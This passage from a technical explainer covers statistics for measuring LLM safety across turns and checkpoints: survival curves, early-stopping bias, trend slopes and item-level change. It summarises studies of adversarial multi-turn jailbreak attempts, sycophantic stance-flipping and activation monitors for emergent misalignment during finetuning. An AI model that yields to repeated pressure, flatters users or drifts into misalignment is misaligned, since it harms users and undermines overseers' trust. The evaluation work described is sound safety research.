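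Rein and colleagues had tried to label individual replies. The same three clinicians rated 492 of them for safety and for whether they were fit to send, but agreement (kappa) was only about 0.03 for safety and 0.05 for fitness to send, compared with 0.64 for the checklist items on final replies. Rein and colleagues withdrew the turn-by-turn analysis. Models scored lower on conversations with several turns (68.5%) than on single exchanges (74.2%), but the researchers cannot tell whether the replies got worse as the conversation went on.

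Kappa can be low even when raters mostly agree, because chance agreement is already high if nearly every item gets the same label. On checklist items about safety disclaimers, the clinicians gave the same verdict 92.8% of the time, yet kappa was 0.274. This effect may partly explain the kappa of 0.03. Another possible reason is that "is this reply safe?" leaves more room for interpretation than a specific checklist item. The mean, the worst turn and the time of the first failure all depend on the label for each turn, so an evaluator should first check how reliable those labels are.

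### The any-turn failure rate

The any-turn failure rate is the number of conversations with at least one failure divided by the total number of conversations. A conversation counts as safe only if every turn is safe, so the rate doesn't measure whether the model recovered after a failure.

As series A showed, the failure rates at the individual turns do not determine it. For 100 conversations with a failure rate of 10% at each of five turns, the possibilities include:

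| How the failures are spread | Any-turn failure rate |
|---|---|
| The same ten conversations fail at every turn | 10% |
| Turns are independent | 41% |
| No conversation fails twice | 50% |

The middle figure comes from multiplying the chances of passing each turn. A conversation with a 0.9 chance of passing each turn has a 0.9⁵ = 0.59 chance of passing all five, which leaves a 41% chance of at least one failure. If the failure rate *y*ₜ differs between turns, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *y*₁)(1 − *y*₂)…(1 − *y*_T).

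Real conversations usually fall between the extremes. Jamil and Schmitt's three failure rates for medication advice would give an any-turn rate of 87% if the turns were independent. The actual rate was 71.6%, and the lowest possible was 63.0%, so failures were concentrated in some of the conversations. This is partly because the data combine eight models, some of which failed much more often than others.

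The any-turn rate can only rise as conversations get longer. With independent turns and a 10% failure rate per turn, it is 41% after five turns, 65% after ten and 93% after 25. A supplement to *DistressBench* contains 20 deliberately adversarial conversations of roughly 40 exchanges each, and 18 of them include at least one violation. An independent failure rate of only 5.6% per turn would be enough to produce this 90% rate. The labels apply to whole conversations, so they don't show when the first violation occurred.

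Errors by the judge add up in the same way. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe replies, independently at each turn, it will flag at least one reply in 18% of safe ten-turn conversations but raise the mean failure rate by only 2 percentage points.

### Time to first failure

Two models can have the same any-turn rate even if one usually fails at turn 1 and the other at turn 8. The time to first failure, which is the number of the first turn at which a conversation fails, distinguishes them.

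Averaging the time to first failure is difficult because some conversations never fail during the test. If a conversation is still safe when the test ends at turn 8, the evaluator knows only that its first failure would come later, if at all. Statisticians call such an observation censored. A conversation is also censored if the user leaves before any failure. Ignoring censored conversations makes the model look worse than it is, because only the failures remain. So does treating the last observed turn as the time of failure.

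The Kaplan-Meier estimate, a standard method in medical research, uses each conversation for as long as the evaluator observed it. It estimates survival, the share of conversations that get past turn *t* without a failure. At each turn, the evaluator does the following:

1. Count the conversations still at risk, meaning those that have reached this turn without an earlier failure.
2. Divide the number that fail at this turn by the number at risk. The result is the hazard, the chance of failing now after getting this far safely.
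3. Multiply the survival so far by one minus the hazard.

In symbols, *S*(*t*) = Π(1 − *dᵢ*/*nᵢ*), where *dᵢ* is the number of failures at turn *i*, *nᵢ* is the number at risk, and the product runs over all turns up to *t*. Here is an invented example with 100 conversations, in which some users leave early:

| Turn | At risk | Fail | Hazard | Survival | Leave safely afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
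| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 0.80 | 20 |
| 2 | 60 | 15 | 25% | 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60 | 15 |
| 3 | 30 | 6 | 20% | 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48 | – |

The Kaplan-Meier estimate is that 52% of conversations would fail by turn 3 if everyone stayed. The any-turn rate in the data is only 41%, because it counts the 35 users who left early as safe. Excluding those users gives 41 failures among 65 conversations, or 63%, which is too high. The Kaplan-Meier estimate is right only if the users who left would have had failures as often as those who stayed. If users tend to leave when a conversation is going badly, the estimate will be too low.

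When every conversation runs for the full length of the test, the Kaplan-Meier survival at the last turn equals one minus the any-turn failure rate. The whole curve is still useful because it shows when the failures occur. The sum of the survival figures is the average number of safe turns before the first failure, within the length of the test. In the example this is 0.80 + 0.60 + 0.48 = 1.88 out of a possible three.

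### Survival analysis of language models

*SaFeR-Steer* applies the Kaplan-Meier method to dialogues of up to ten turns. For the smaller model before training, an estimated 6.0% of dialogues get past turn 8 without a failure, so 94% fail by then, compared with an any-turn rate of 82.1%. Censoring is again a likely reason for the difference, because dialogues that end before turn 8 have fewer chances to fail, but the two measures may also define failure differently.

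The definition of a failure can change the curve considerably. On *SaFeR-Steer*'s scale, negative scores mean harmful content, 0 is a bare refusal, 2 is a refusal that lectures the user, and 3 is a firm, neutral refusal. If only negative scores count as failures, the trained model's ten-turn survival is 80%. Under the standard rule, which counts anything below 2, it is 71%. If lecturing refusals also count, it is 42%. A statement such as "71% of dialogues stay safe for ten turns" therefore depends on the definition, but the conclusion that training helped does not, because the untrained model stays below 10% in all three cases.

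Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, studied a different kind of failure. They gave nine models 700 questions from academic subjects and challenged each correct first answer up to eight times. The first answer inconsistent with the correct one counted as the failure, and they censored conversations that had no such answer after eight rounds. They then fitted statistical models that relate the risk of failure to what happens in the conversation. These included the Cox model, which multiplies a baseline hazard by a factor that depends on features such as the length of the user's message, and the accelerated failure time model, in which such features stretch or shrink the time until failure.

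In both types, abrupt changes in meaning from one user message to the next were associated with earlier failure. For GPT-4o, the hazard ratio in the Cox model, the factor that multiplies the hazard, was about 4.7. But a larger total change over the conversation was protective in both types. Li and colleagues suggest that models adapt as the conversation develops, and take the agreement between the two types as evidence that the effect is real.

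A simpler possible explanation is that long survival produces a large total, rather than a large total prolonging survival. The total can only grow as a conversation continues, so a conversation that survives eight rounds has more time to accumulate change than one that fails at round 2. The accelerated failure time model describes each conversation by overall figures such as this total, so it would have this problem if the total stops at the failure. The Cox model is less exposed because it compares conversations at the same turn. Li and colleagues also describe the quarter of conversations with the largest total change as high-risk, with a median survival of 4.2 rounds against at least 7.8 for low-risk conversations, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect.

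Evaluators can also use a survival curve to warn of failure during a conversation. If a conversation has not failed by turn *t*, its chance of failing within the next two turns is 1 − *S*(*t* + 2)/*S*(*t*). In the invented example above, a conversation that has passed turn 1 without failing has a 1 − 0.48/0.80 = 40% chance of failing at turn 2 or 3. Li and colleagues used their fitted model to calculate this risk for 140 new conversations. Their system raised an alarm before the failure in 76% of the 88 conversations that failed, and raised a false alarm in 19% of the 52 that did not.

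### Counting changes of position

Some tests of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts, use similar measures. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) introduced SYCON Bench, which has 500 five-turn conversations in which the user repeatedly challenges or questions the model. Its two metrics, as defined in *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), are Turn of Flip, the number of turns before the model first changes its stance, and Number of Flip, how often the model changes its stance. If the first change comes at turn 3, Turn of Flip is therefore 2, while the time to first failure as defined above is 3.

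Used on their own, the two metrics can rank a model that corrects itself below one that never recovers. If two models give in at turn 2 and only one returns to its original position at turn 3, Turn of Flip is 1 for both, but the model that recovered has two flips and the other has one. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) object in *FIGS* that SYCON Bench does not distinguish giving in to pressure from a justified change of mind. In their own benchmark, a model fails if it refuses to revise its answer when the user has supplied good evidence.

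The average Turn of Flip also depends on the length of the conversation. If a model has a 10% chance of changing its stance at each turn, 59% of five-turn conversations will end without a change. If the evaluator records 5 for each of these, the average is 3.7, although the model would keep its stance for nine turns on average without a turn limit. *SPINE* (2026) tests models in conversations of up to 25 turns. With that limit, 7% of the conversations would end without a change, and the average would be 8.4.

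### When the test stops at the first failure

Many evaluators end a conversation as soon as the model fails. This saves money and loses no information if they only want to know when the first failure occurs. But then only conversations that have been safe so far reach the later turns, and these may differ from the rest.

Suppose half of all conversations have a 40% chance of failing at each turn, perhaps because of their subject, and the other half never fail. With 1,000 conversations, the expected results are:

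| Turn | Still running | Of these, able to fail | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 200 | 20.0% |
| 2 | 800 | 300 | 120 | 15.0% |
| 3 | 680 | 180 | 72 | 10.6% |
| 4 | 608 | 108 | 43 | 7.1% |

The observed failure rate falls at every turn, even though no conversation has changed. Those that could fail still have a 40% chance at turn 4, but most of them have already left the test. Their departure also lowers the mean. Pooling all the replies gives 435 failures out of 3,088, or 14%, whereas the rate would be 20% at every turn if all the conversations had continued. The survival curve still correctly describes first failures, but a falling hazard does not show that individual conversations are becoming safer.

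*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) tested three models on five harmful requests in 15 conversations of up to ten rounds, one for each pairing of model and request. Three judges scored every reply from 1 for a flat refusal to 5 for full compliance, and a conversation stopped when their median score reached 4. Four conversations stopped early, three at round 1 and one at round 2. In the others, scores varied at first and then settled between 1 and 2 by rounds 6 to 10. Owiredu-Ashley considers this consistent with models refusing more firmly under repeated pressure.

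The number of rounds shows how far early stopping could explain the result. The 15 conversations lasted 7.67 rounds on average, or 115 in total. The four that failed lasted five rounds between them, so the other 11 must all have run for the full ten. From round 3 onwards the average therefore covers the same 11 conversations, and any later decline cannot come from conversations dropping out. Dropouts can, however, explain the early decline. If the 12 conversations that passed round 1 averaged 1.5 in that round, the three scores of 5 would raise the overall average to 2.2, and it would fall back to 1.5 at round 2 even if the remaining conversations' scores didn't change.

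The failure rate was 3 out of 15 at round 1, 1 out of 12 at round 2 and zero after that. Hardening could produce this sequence, but so could a few combinations of model and request that were easy to break from the start. Scores in later rounds may also be lower because the tests were weaker. The model that wrote the user's messages produced nothing in three of the rounds, and in longer pilot conversations it tended to drift from its task. Owiredu-Ashley warns against treating any of the results as a stable property of a model, because each combination was tested in only one conversation.

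One way to test for hardening is to let every conversation run to the end, even after a failure. In the example with 1,000 conversations, the failure rate would then be 20% at every turn. With real models, however, an unsafe reply could itself change the failure rate at later turns. Another way is to repeat each request many times and calculate its failure rate separately. Among conversations still running, the requests that can cause failures would then have a 40% failure rate at every turn, and the apparent improvement would disappear.

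## Computing slopes and other measures of change

A trend measure compares a model's behaviour on different occasions, so the evaluator needs scores from the same conversations or test items throughout. A test that stops at the first failure does not provide these. The evaluator also needs reliable labels for every turn, which Rein and colleagues could not get for DistressBench. The calculations below assume both conditions hold.

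### The least-squares slope

The slope of the least-squares line is

slope = Σ (*tᵢ* − *t̄*)(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*) / Σ (*tᵢ* − *t̄*)²,

where *tᵢ* is the position of occasion *i*, *yᵢ* is its failure rate, and *t̄* and *ȳ* are the averages over all occasions. Series B from the earlier example has failure rates of 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18%, and series D has 2, 12, 12, 12 and 12%. Both have a mean of 10%, and the mean position is turn 3.

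| Turn | Distance from turn 3 | B minus 10 | Product | D minus 10 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −8 | 16 | −8 | 16 |
| 2 | −1 | −4 | 4 | +2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| 4 | +1 | +4 | 4 | +2 | 2 |
| 5 | +2 | +8 | 16 | +2 | 4 |
| Sum | | | 40 | | 20 |

The squared distances add up to 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10, so the slope is 40/10 = +4 points per turn for B and 20/10 = +2 for D.

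The first and last measurements affect the slope most. If a judge's mistake adds 10 points to the rate at turn 5, the slope rises by 2 points per turn. The same mistake at turn 4 raises the slope by 1 point per turn, and at turn 3 it has no effect.

### Alternatives to the slope

The simplest alternative is the last value minus the first, which is +16 points for B and +10 for D. It suits before-and-after questions but uses only two measurements, so an unusual result at either end directly distorts the difference.

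To set an alarm, a developer can choose a threshold in advance and record when the failure rate first exceeds the baseline by more than that amount. With a threshold of 5 points, this happens at turn 3 for B and at turn 2 for D. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each checkpoint with the one before it. In its example, three successive versions of a medical assistant recommend urgent care in 85%, 90% and 20% of the cases that need it. With a threshold of 10 points, only the fall from 90% to 20% counts as a shift in behaviour. This method detects sudden changes well but can miss slow ones. B's failure rate rises by 4 points at every turn, so it never crosses a 5-point threshold between neighbouring turns, even though it ends nine times as high as it began.

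The Theil-Sen slope is the median of the slopes between all pairs of occasions. Five turns make ten pairs. In B every pair has a slope of 4, so the median is 4. In D the four pairs that include turn 1 have slopes of 10, 5, 3.3 and 2.5, and the other six have a slope of 0, so the median is 0. One faulty occasion has little effect on the Theil-Sen slope. If a broken judge gave B a rate of 48% at turn 5 instead of 18%, the least-squares slope would jump from 4 to 10, while the Theil-Sen slope would stay at 4. In D, however, the unusual occasion is real, and the method misses the only change in the series.

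The Mann-Kendall test measures the direction of change, not its size. Its score is the number of pairs of occasions in which the later rate is higher minus the number in which it is lower. B scores 10, the maximum for five occasions. If the order of its rates were random, the probability that they would only rise or only fall would be 2 in 120, so the p-value is 0.017. D scores 4, because six of its pairs are ties, and its p-value is 0.4. A series of 10.0, 10.1, 10.2, 10.3 and 10.4% would score the same as B, so the test can't show whether a change matters. The smallest possible p-value is 0.33 with three occasions and 0.083 with four, so the test is useless for three-turn conversations. It also assumes that occasions are independent, but neighbouring checkpoints of one training run are not.

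A change-point model replaces the sloping line with a step. In the simplest form, the evaluator splits the series in two, calculates the mean of each part, and chooses the split with the smallest sum of squared errors. For D, a split after turn 1 leaves no error, whereas the straight line leaves 40. For B, the line fits exactly and the best step leaves 40. Ciaperoni and colleagues suggest this kind of method for locating a shift in a long series of checkpoints. Even pure noise has a best split, so the evaluator has to account for having searched for the split when judging whether the step is real.

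| Measure | B | D | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares slope, points per turn | +4 | +2 | Roughly steady change |
| Last minus first, points | +16 | +10 | Before-and-after questions |
| First turn more than 5 points above turn 1 | 3 | 2 | Alarms and stopping rules |
| Theil-Sen slope, points per turn | +4 | 0 | Steady change with an occasional faulty result |
| Mann-Kendall score, from −10 to 10 | 10 | 4 | Change in one direction, of unknown shape |
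| Best place for a single step | After turn 2 or 3 | After turn 1 | One sudden change |

### Percentage points or odds

A rise in the failure rate from 2% to 4% and a rise from 48% to 50% are both 2 percentage points, or two more failed replies per hundred. But the first rise doubles the failure rate, while the second hardly changes it. The odds ratio shows this difference. The odds are failures divided by passes, so they go from 2/98 to 4/96 in the first case, a ratio of 2.04, and from 48/52 to 50/50 in the second, a ratio of 1.08.

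Percentage points are better for estimating harm, because the number of people affected depends on the number of additional failures. Odds are better for noticing that a rare behaviour has become much more common. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a trend to pass/fail data, uses the logarithm of the odds:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bt*.

Here *p* is the probability of failure at occasion *t*, and *eᵇ* is the factor by which the odds change from one occasion to the next. A series can look different depending on the scale. B rises steadily in points, but its odds triple between turns 1 and 2 and grow by only 35% between turns 4 and 5.

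As shown earlier, a strict judge that adds five points to every rate doesn't change B's slope in points, while a judge that misses half of all failures halves it. The strict judge lowers the ratio of B's last rate to its first from 9 to 3.3, but the judge that misses half of all failures leaves it at 9.

Ratios are undefined when there are no failures at the start. A common remedy is to add half a failure and half a pass to each count. For a model that goes from 0 to 2 failures in 100 conversations, this gives an odds ratio of 5.1. Adding a tenth instead of a half gives about 21. With counts this small, reporting the raw numbers is clearer.

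A model that fails 90% of the time at turn 1 can get worse by at most 10 points. Because of this ceiling, a flat slope may only mean that the model had little room to deteriorate. If its failure rate rises from 90% to 99%, the change is +9 points, compared with +16 for B, but the odds ratio is about 11 for both. Odds ratios make the two changes easier to compare, but they are sensitive to single failures near 100%. With 100 conversations, one fewer failure at the end would reduce the first model's odds ratio from 11 to 5.4. A better solution is to include test items that the model handles safely at first, so that its failure rate can move in either direction.

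### The spacing of checkpoints

For checkpoints, the slope also depends on how the evaluator measures the distance between them. For example, four checkpoints might fall at steps 0, 100, 200 and 1,000. The squared distances from their mean position, step 325, add up to 627,500. The last checkpoint contributes 455,625 of this, or 73%, so it largely determines the slope.

Evaluators also commonly use the checkpoint number (1, 2, 3, 4) as the axis, which gives the first and last checkpoints equal influence, or the logarithm of the step count, which spreads out the early part of training. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so evaluators who want to keep the first checkpoint, at step 0, add a constant to every step count. If they add 1, the first checkpoint contributes 67% of the squared distances and the last contributes 28%.

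The choice can even reverse the direction of the trend. If the failure rates at the four checkpoints are 20, 10, 10 and 20%, the results are:

| Horizontal axis | Slope |
|---|---|
| Training step | +0.56 points per 100 steps |
| Checkpoint number | 0 points per checkpoint |
| Logarithm of (step + 1) | −1.3 points per tenfold increase |
| Logarithm of (step + 100) | +2.3 points per tenfold increase |

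The example is extreme because the series falls and then rises, so no straight line describes it well. Step count is the natural axis for estimating how much the behaviour would change with further training at the same pace. A logarithmic axis suits behaviour that changes fastest at the start of training, as it did for OLMo 3. Checkpoint number is harder to defend because the slope depends on when the developers happened to save the model.

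### Slopes in a child-safety benchmark

*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) used slopes to study how chatbots respond to children. A language model played a child aged 7 to 11 in 100 scenarios, each with a goal such as getting an unsuitable explanation through innocent follow-up questions. It held a five-turn conversation with each of twelve models, once with an instruction stating the child's age and once without. Another model scored every reply from 1 to 5 (best) on content safety, suitability for the age group, emotional support, moral guidance and setting boundaries.

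The average of the five scores, *Q*, is the outcome in this model:

*Q* = β₀ + β₁*t* + *u* + ε.

The term *u* is different for each conversation and allows some conversations to score higher than others throughout. The slope β₁ is the same for all conversations with a given model, and ε is the remaining variation. Because higher scores are better, β₁ is negative when quality declines. Arif and colleagues report −β₁ instead, so that a positive number means decline. These are the results for six of the models, in points lost per turn:

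| Model | Age not stated | Age stated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.198 | +0.206 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.180 | +0.222 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | +0.008 | +0.039 |
| GPT-5 Mini | +0.001 | +0.011 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.022 | +0.011 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.041 | +0.031 |

Llama 3.3 70B therefore loses about 0.8 points between turn 1 and turn 5. A reader who mistook these figures for ordinary slopes of a quality score would conclude that the model was improving fastest. Writing "loses 0.2 points per turn" avoids the confusion.

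Claude and Gemma 4 appear to improve slightly over the conversation when they haven't been told the child's age, and to get slightly worse when they have. The limits of the scale may partly explain this. When Arif and colleagues tested single questions with no sign that a child was asking, the models' average scores were between 2.7 and 3.3. Stating the age raised all of them above 3.8, and the best model reached 4.98. A model that starts near 5 can barely improve but can get worse, while one that starts lower can improve as it becomes clear that the user is a child. Across all models, the difference in slope between the two settings was not significant (p = 0.127).

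The researchers also calculated a peak drop, which is the score at turn 1 minus the lowest score at any later turn. The largest they report is 0.959 points. This measure catches a temporary lapse that a slope would mostly miss, but random variation inflates it, as it does any measure based on the worst score. If scores varied independently around a constant level with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the average peak drop would be about 0.5 points.

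The slope of an overall score doesn't show what is getting worse. For Llama 3.3 70B when no age is stated, emotional support falls by 0.307 points per turn and content safety by 0.056. Arif and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to more generic refusals and less emotional support, especially in the Llama models, rather than a general increase in harmful content. A parent might care about both kinds of decline, but a developer would need a different remedy for each.

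### When the trend is curved

A single slope is a poor summary if most of the change happens early. In the long adversarial conversations that Salmani and Lewis studied, the model GPT-OSS-20B gave safe replies to one prompt at a rate of 0.90 at depth 1, 0.46 at depth 11 and 0.28 at depth 101. Its failure rate therefore rose by about 4.4 points per step of depth at first and by 0.2 afterwards. Only every second step is a model reply, so the rise per reply is 8.8 points and then 0.4. The other combinations of model and prompt have the same shape:

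| Model and prompt | Failure rate at depth 1 | Depth 11 | Depth 101 | Points per reply up to depth 11 | Points per reply after depth 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 10% | 54% | 72% | 8.8 | 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 0% | 45% | 62% | 9.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 0% | 57% | 78% | 11.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapons | 0% | 39% | 56% | 7.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 15% | 62% | 85% | 9.4 | 0.5 |
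| Gemma 4 26B, weapons | 0% | 48% | 64% | 9.6 | 0.4 |

The figures for depth 11 and depth 101 come from separate experiments. In the first, the model and the simulated user each wrote two alternative messages at every turn, and the researchers followed every branch, which produced 2,048 replies at depth 11 for each of ten seeds. The number of branches doubles at each step, so they followed single paths for the longer conversations. Salmani and Lewis report that the two experiments agree at the depths they share, which makes it less likely that the bend comes from the change in method. The starting rate is less certain, because the first experiment has only two replies per seed at depth 1, or 20 in all. If GPT-OSS-20B's true starting rate were 20% instead of 10%, its early rise would still be 6.8 points per reply, far above the later 0.4.

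GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate rose more slowly after depth 11. Extending the line from that depth would have predicted failure every time within six more replies, but the model still gave a safe reply 28% of the time 45 replies later. The 100% ceiling does not explain the slowdown, since the failure rate at depth 11 could still rise by 46 points. The slowdown is even sharper on the log-odds scale, which allows for the ceiling.

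When the trend is curved, an evaluator can fit separate slopes to the early and late parts, or replace the turn number with its logarithm. For GPT-OSS-20B, the logarithm reduces the ratio between the early and late slopes from about 22:1 to about 3:1, so some of the curve remains. Instead of a slope, an evaluator can also report the failure rate at a few chosen turns, such as the first, sixth and fifty-first replies.

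Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, checked how much of a trend came from the first turn. They studied internal activity instead of failures. For each of eight models they trained probes, which are directions in the model's internal activations that separate, for example, replies written in a happy manner from replies written in a sad one. They then tracked the probe scores over 100 ten-turn conversations per model. A logarithmic turn term fitted the data better than a linear one for all four of the states they measured. These are the estimated changes, averaged over the eight models, in standard deviations (SD) of the probe score:

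| State | Turn 1 to turn 10 | Turn 2 to turn 10, refitted without turn 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | −0.63 | −0.17 |
| Interest | −0.51 | −0.33 |
| Focus | −0.33 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Impulsivity | +0.64 | +0.14 |

Leaving out turn 1 should reduce the change somewhat, because the period is shorter. On a logarithmic axis, the distance from turn 2 to turn 10 is 70% of the distance from turn 1 to turn 10. If the scores followed a perfect logarithmic curve, the change from turn 2 to turn 10 would therefore be −0.44 for wellbeing and −0.36 for interest. The actual change in interest is close to this. The changes in wellbeing, focus and impulsivity are much smaller than a logarithmic curve would predict, so they look more like a jump after the first reply followed by a slight drift. A developer who saw only the −0.63 figure could wrongly expect wellbeing scores to keep falling at a similar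 pace in longer conversations.

A measuring instrument's sensitivity can also change during a series. To test their probes, Martorell and Bianchi told the models to reply in the most or least interested way possible. The two sets of scores differed by 3.2 SD at turn 1 but 2.4 SD at later turns. That was still enough to tell them apart, but a probe that becomes less sensitive can create or hide some drift. Safety evaluators could check a judge in the same way, by inserting replies of known quality at different turns.

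The choice of instrument mattered more than the choice of slope. Martorell and Bianchi also asked the models to rate their own states from 0 to 9. Over the ten turns, the self-ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose, while the corresponding probe scores fell. Within a given turn, replies that scored higher on the wellbeing probe tended to have slightly higher self-ratings in all eight models. But when the researchers pooled all the turns, this relationship became significantly negative in two of the models, because the opposite trends over time outweighed it. Evaluators checking whether two safety measures agree should therefore compare them within turns as well as over the whole conversation.

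### Sudden changes

Some behaviours may appear abruptly during training. Ciaperoni and colleagues count emergent misalignment among them, in which training a model on narrow harmful material, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. For such behaviours, when the failure rate crosses a dangerous level matters more to a developer than how fast it is rising.

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried to detect this crossing from a model's internal activity. They trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on small datasets using LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Every ten training steps, they measured how far the model's activations had moved along seven directions that represent traits such as honesty, harmlessness and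 power-seeking. A statistical model then predicted the share of misaligned replies from these seven numbers. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if the actual share was above 6%.

The researchers tested the monitor on 36 training runs with datasets it had not seen. It missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones. The model became dangerous in 24 of the runs, and in 20 of these (83%) the monitor raised an alarm at or before the first dangerous checkpoint. The 83% is more relevant to stopping a run in time than the miss rate is. Dangerous runs averaged about nine dangerous checkpoints out of 13 (217 in total), so the miss rate mostly measures whether the monitor recognises danger that has already begun. The 83% also includes alarms raised at the first dangerous checkpoint itself, which give no advance warning.

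The experiment tested the model every ten steps, so it can't show whether the onset was a jump in a single step or a steady rise over ten. When Nghiem and colleagues trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the size of the internal shift had already levelled off by step 10. A slope fitted from that point on would be close to zero, although the model had changed a great deal. A developer who expects fast changes would do better to save checkpoints more often at the start and test these early ones only if a later one looks suspicious.

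Reducing the seven directions to one measure of overall drift also lost information. Two Llama runs had almost the same overall drift, but one produced misaligned replies 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. So evaluators can use an internal measure to help decide when to run a full safety test, but not to replace the test.

A steady rise in the average, like that of series B, can consist entirely of sudden changes within individual conversations. For example, two in every hundred conversations could fail from turn 1 onwards, with four more starting to fail at each later turn. A warning system that waits for early signs of decline within a conversation would then be useless, although someone looking only at the average would expect it to work.

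Pass/fail scores make it hard to tell whether a conversation changes suddenly or gradually, because the score can only jump between 0 and 1 while the underlying chance of failure may be rising slowly. An evaluator can instead sample perhaps 20 replies from the same history at each turn and calculate the failure rate for that conversation alone. The change is sudden if the rate goes from near zero to near 100% within a turn, and gradual if it passes through 10, 30 and 60%. A graded score can also help if the judge uses the middle of the scale consistently.

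### Opposite changes behind a small average

A slope near zero can also come from changes that cancel out. In the child-safety benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite lost 0.008 points per turn overall when the age was not stated. But its replies about sexual content got worse by 0.284 points per turn, while those about physical health, bullying and hate improved slightly. Each category's slope comes from ten scenarios, and with so many models and categories, some slopes will be large by chance. Still, the decline on sexual content was nearly the same, 0.264 points per turn, when the same scenarios were run with the age stated.

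*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) looked for opposite changes on individual test items using the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists developed to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error. Each test item takes the place of a patient. The study compared Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen 2.5 7B with Qwen 3 8B, on 2,000 multiple-choice questions in physics, law, psychology and economics. Each model answered every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, so its accuracy on an item could range from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

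The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate the reliability *r* of each model's item scores. Cacioli split the ten answers into two sets of five, measured how closely the two sets agreed across items, and adjusted the result to apply to all ten answers. The median over 1,000 random splits was 0.973 for Llama 3 and 0.966 for Llama 3.1.
2. Calculate the measurement error of each model, SEM = SD × √(1 − *r*), where SD is the standard deviation of accuracy across items. This gives 0.058 and 0.062. The error of a difference between the models is then √(0.058² + 0.062²) = 0.085.
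3. For each item, divide the change in accuracy by the error of the difference. The change counts as reliable if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

For the Llama models, a change therefore has to be larger than 0.167, which means at least two more or two fewer correct answers out of ten.

Overall accuracy rose 1.6 points between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, from 37.0% to 38.6%. The study's main result is that 21% of the items changed reliably, with 11.0% improving and 10.3% getting worse. Between the Qwen models, accuracy rose 2.8 points and 28% of the items changed. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and better at the other three subjects, while Qwen 3 got worse only at law.

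The percentages are doubtful. For Llama, the study gives 426 of 2,000 items (21%) in one place, but elsewhere it reports 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations, a total of 591 (30%). A more basic problem is that the index uses the same measurement error for every item. Many items were always answered correctly or always answered incorrectly, which makes the average error small, but results on items of medium difficulty vary much more. If both versions of a model had a true accuracy of 50% on an item, their results would still differ by two or more answers out of ten about half the time, and the index would classify each of these differences as a reliable change.

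Cacioli acknowledges that using a single error is a limitation. He reports that using separate errors for each difficulty level gave an even higher number of reliable changes, and concludes that the main analysis is conservative. The calculation for medium items suggests the opposite for that part of the benchmark. He also ran a check that doesn't depend on the formula, in which he randomly swapped the labels of the two versions. For Llama, only 5% of these random arrangements gave more than 229 improvements, and the real data had 321. The 270 deteriorations were also above the limit. For Qwen, the 254 deteriorations were below the corresponding limit of 299, so random relabelling could have produced that many.

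Some changes were too large to dismiss as noise. Among the 426 Llama items, 71% changed by at least four answers out of ten. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 12% of the time, even for an item of medium difficulty. The conclusion that improvements and losses offset each other is therefore more secure than the 21% figure.

Items with extreme scores can mostly move in only one direction. Of the 187 analysed items that Llama 3 answered correctly at least 80% of the time, 105 got reliably worse and none got reliably better. At the other end of the scale, 163 items improved and none got worse. Some of this happens in any repeated test, since an item that scored unusually high by luck the first time will probably score lower the second time. Anyone who retests only the prompts on which the previous checkpoint did best will tend to find a decline, even if the model hasn't changed.

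A single answer per item is a poor guide to these changes. Cacioli compared the index with one run of each Llama model at temperature zero. Of the 425 items that had changed on the index, 179 (42%) showed no change in the single runs. Of the 329 items that had changed in the single runs, 83 showed no reliable change on the index.

The study used a knowledge test and models with only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so its figures may not apply to safety tests or larger models. The method is still easy to transfer. An evaluator can send each harmful request ten times to two checkpoints and list the requests whose failure rate rose sharply, preferably using an error estimate that allows for each request's own variation. If a model stops failing on drug questions but starts failing equally often on weapons questions, the overall failure rate will not change, but the list will show the new failures.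 If a model refuses nearly everything, most requests will score zero at both checkpoints, and the evaluator will need more difficult requests to learn anything from the comparison.

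## How precisely a mean or a slope is known

Every mean and slope so far would have been somewhat different with other conversations, other samples of replies or another training run. The standard error measures this variation, but in its formula, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), *n* must be the number of independent observations. In a series of occasions, that number is usually much smaller than the number of scored replies.

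### What counts as one observation

Pseudoreplication means treating related measurements as independent. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* gives the example of ten rats in two groups, each tested on three days. Counting the 30 results as independent gives a p-value of 0.045, but the same test statistic gives 0.069 with the correct count of ten rats.

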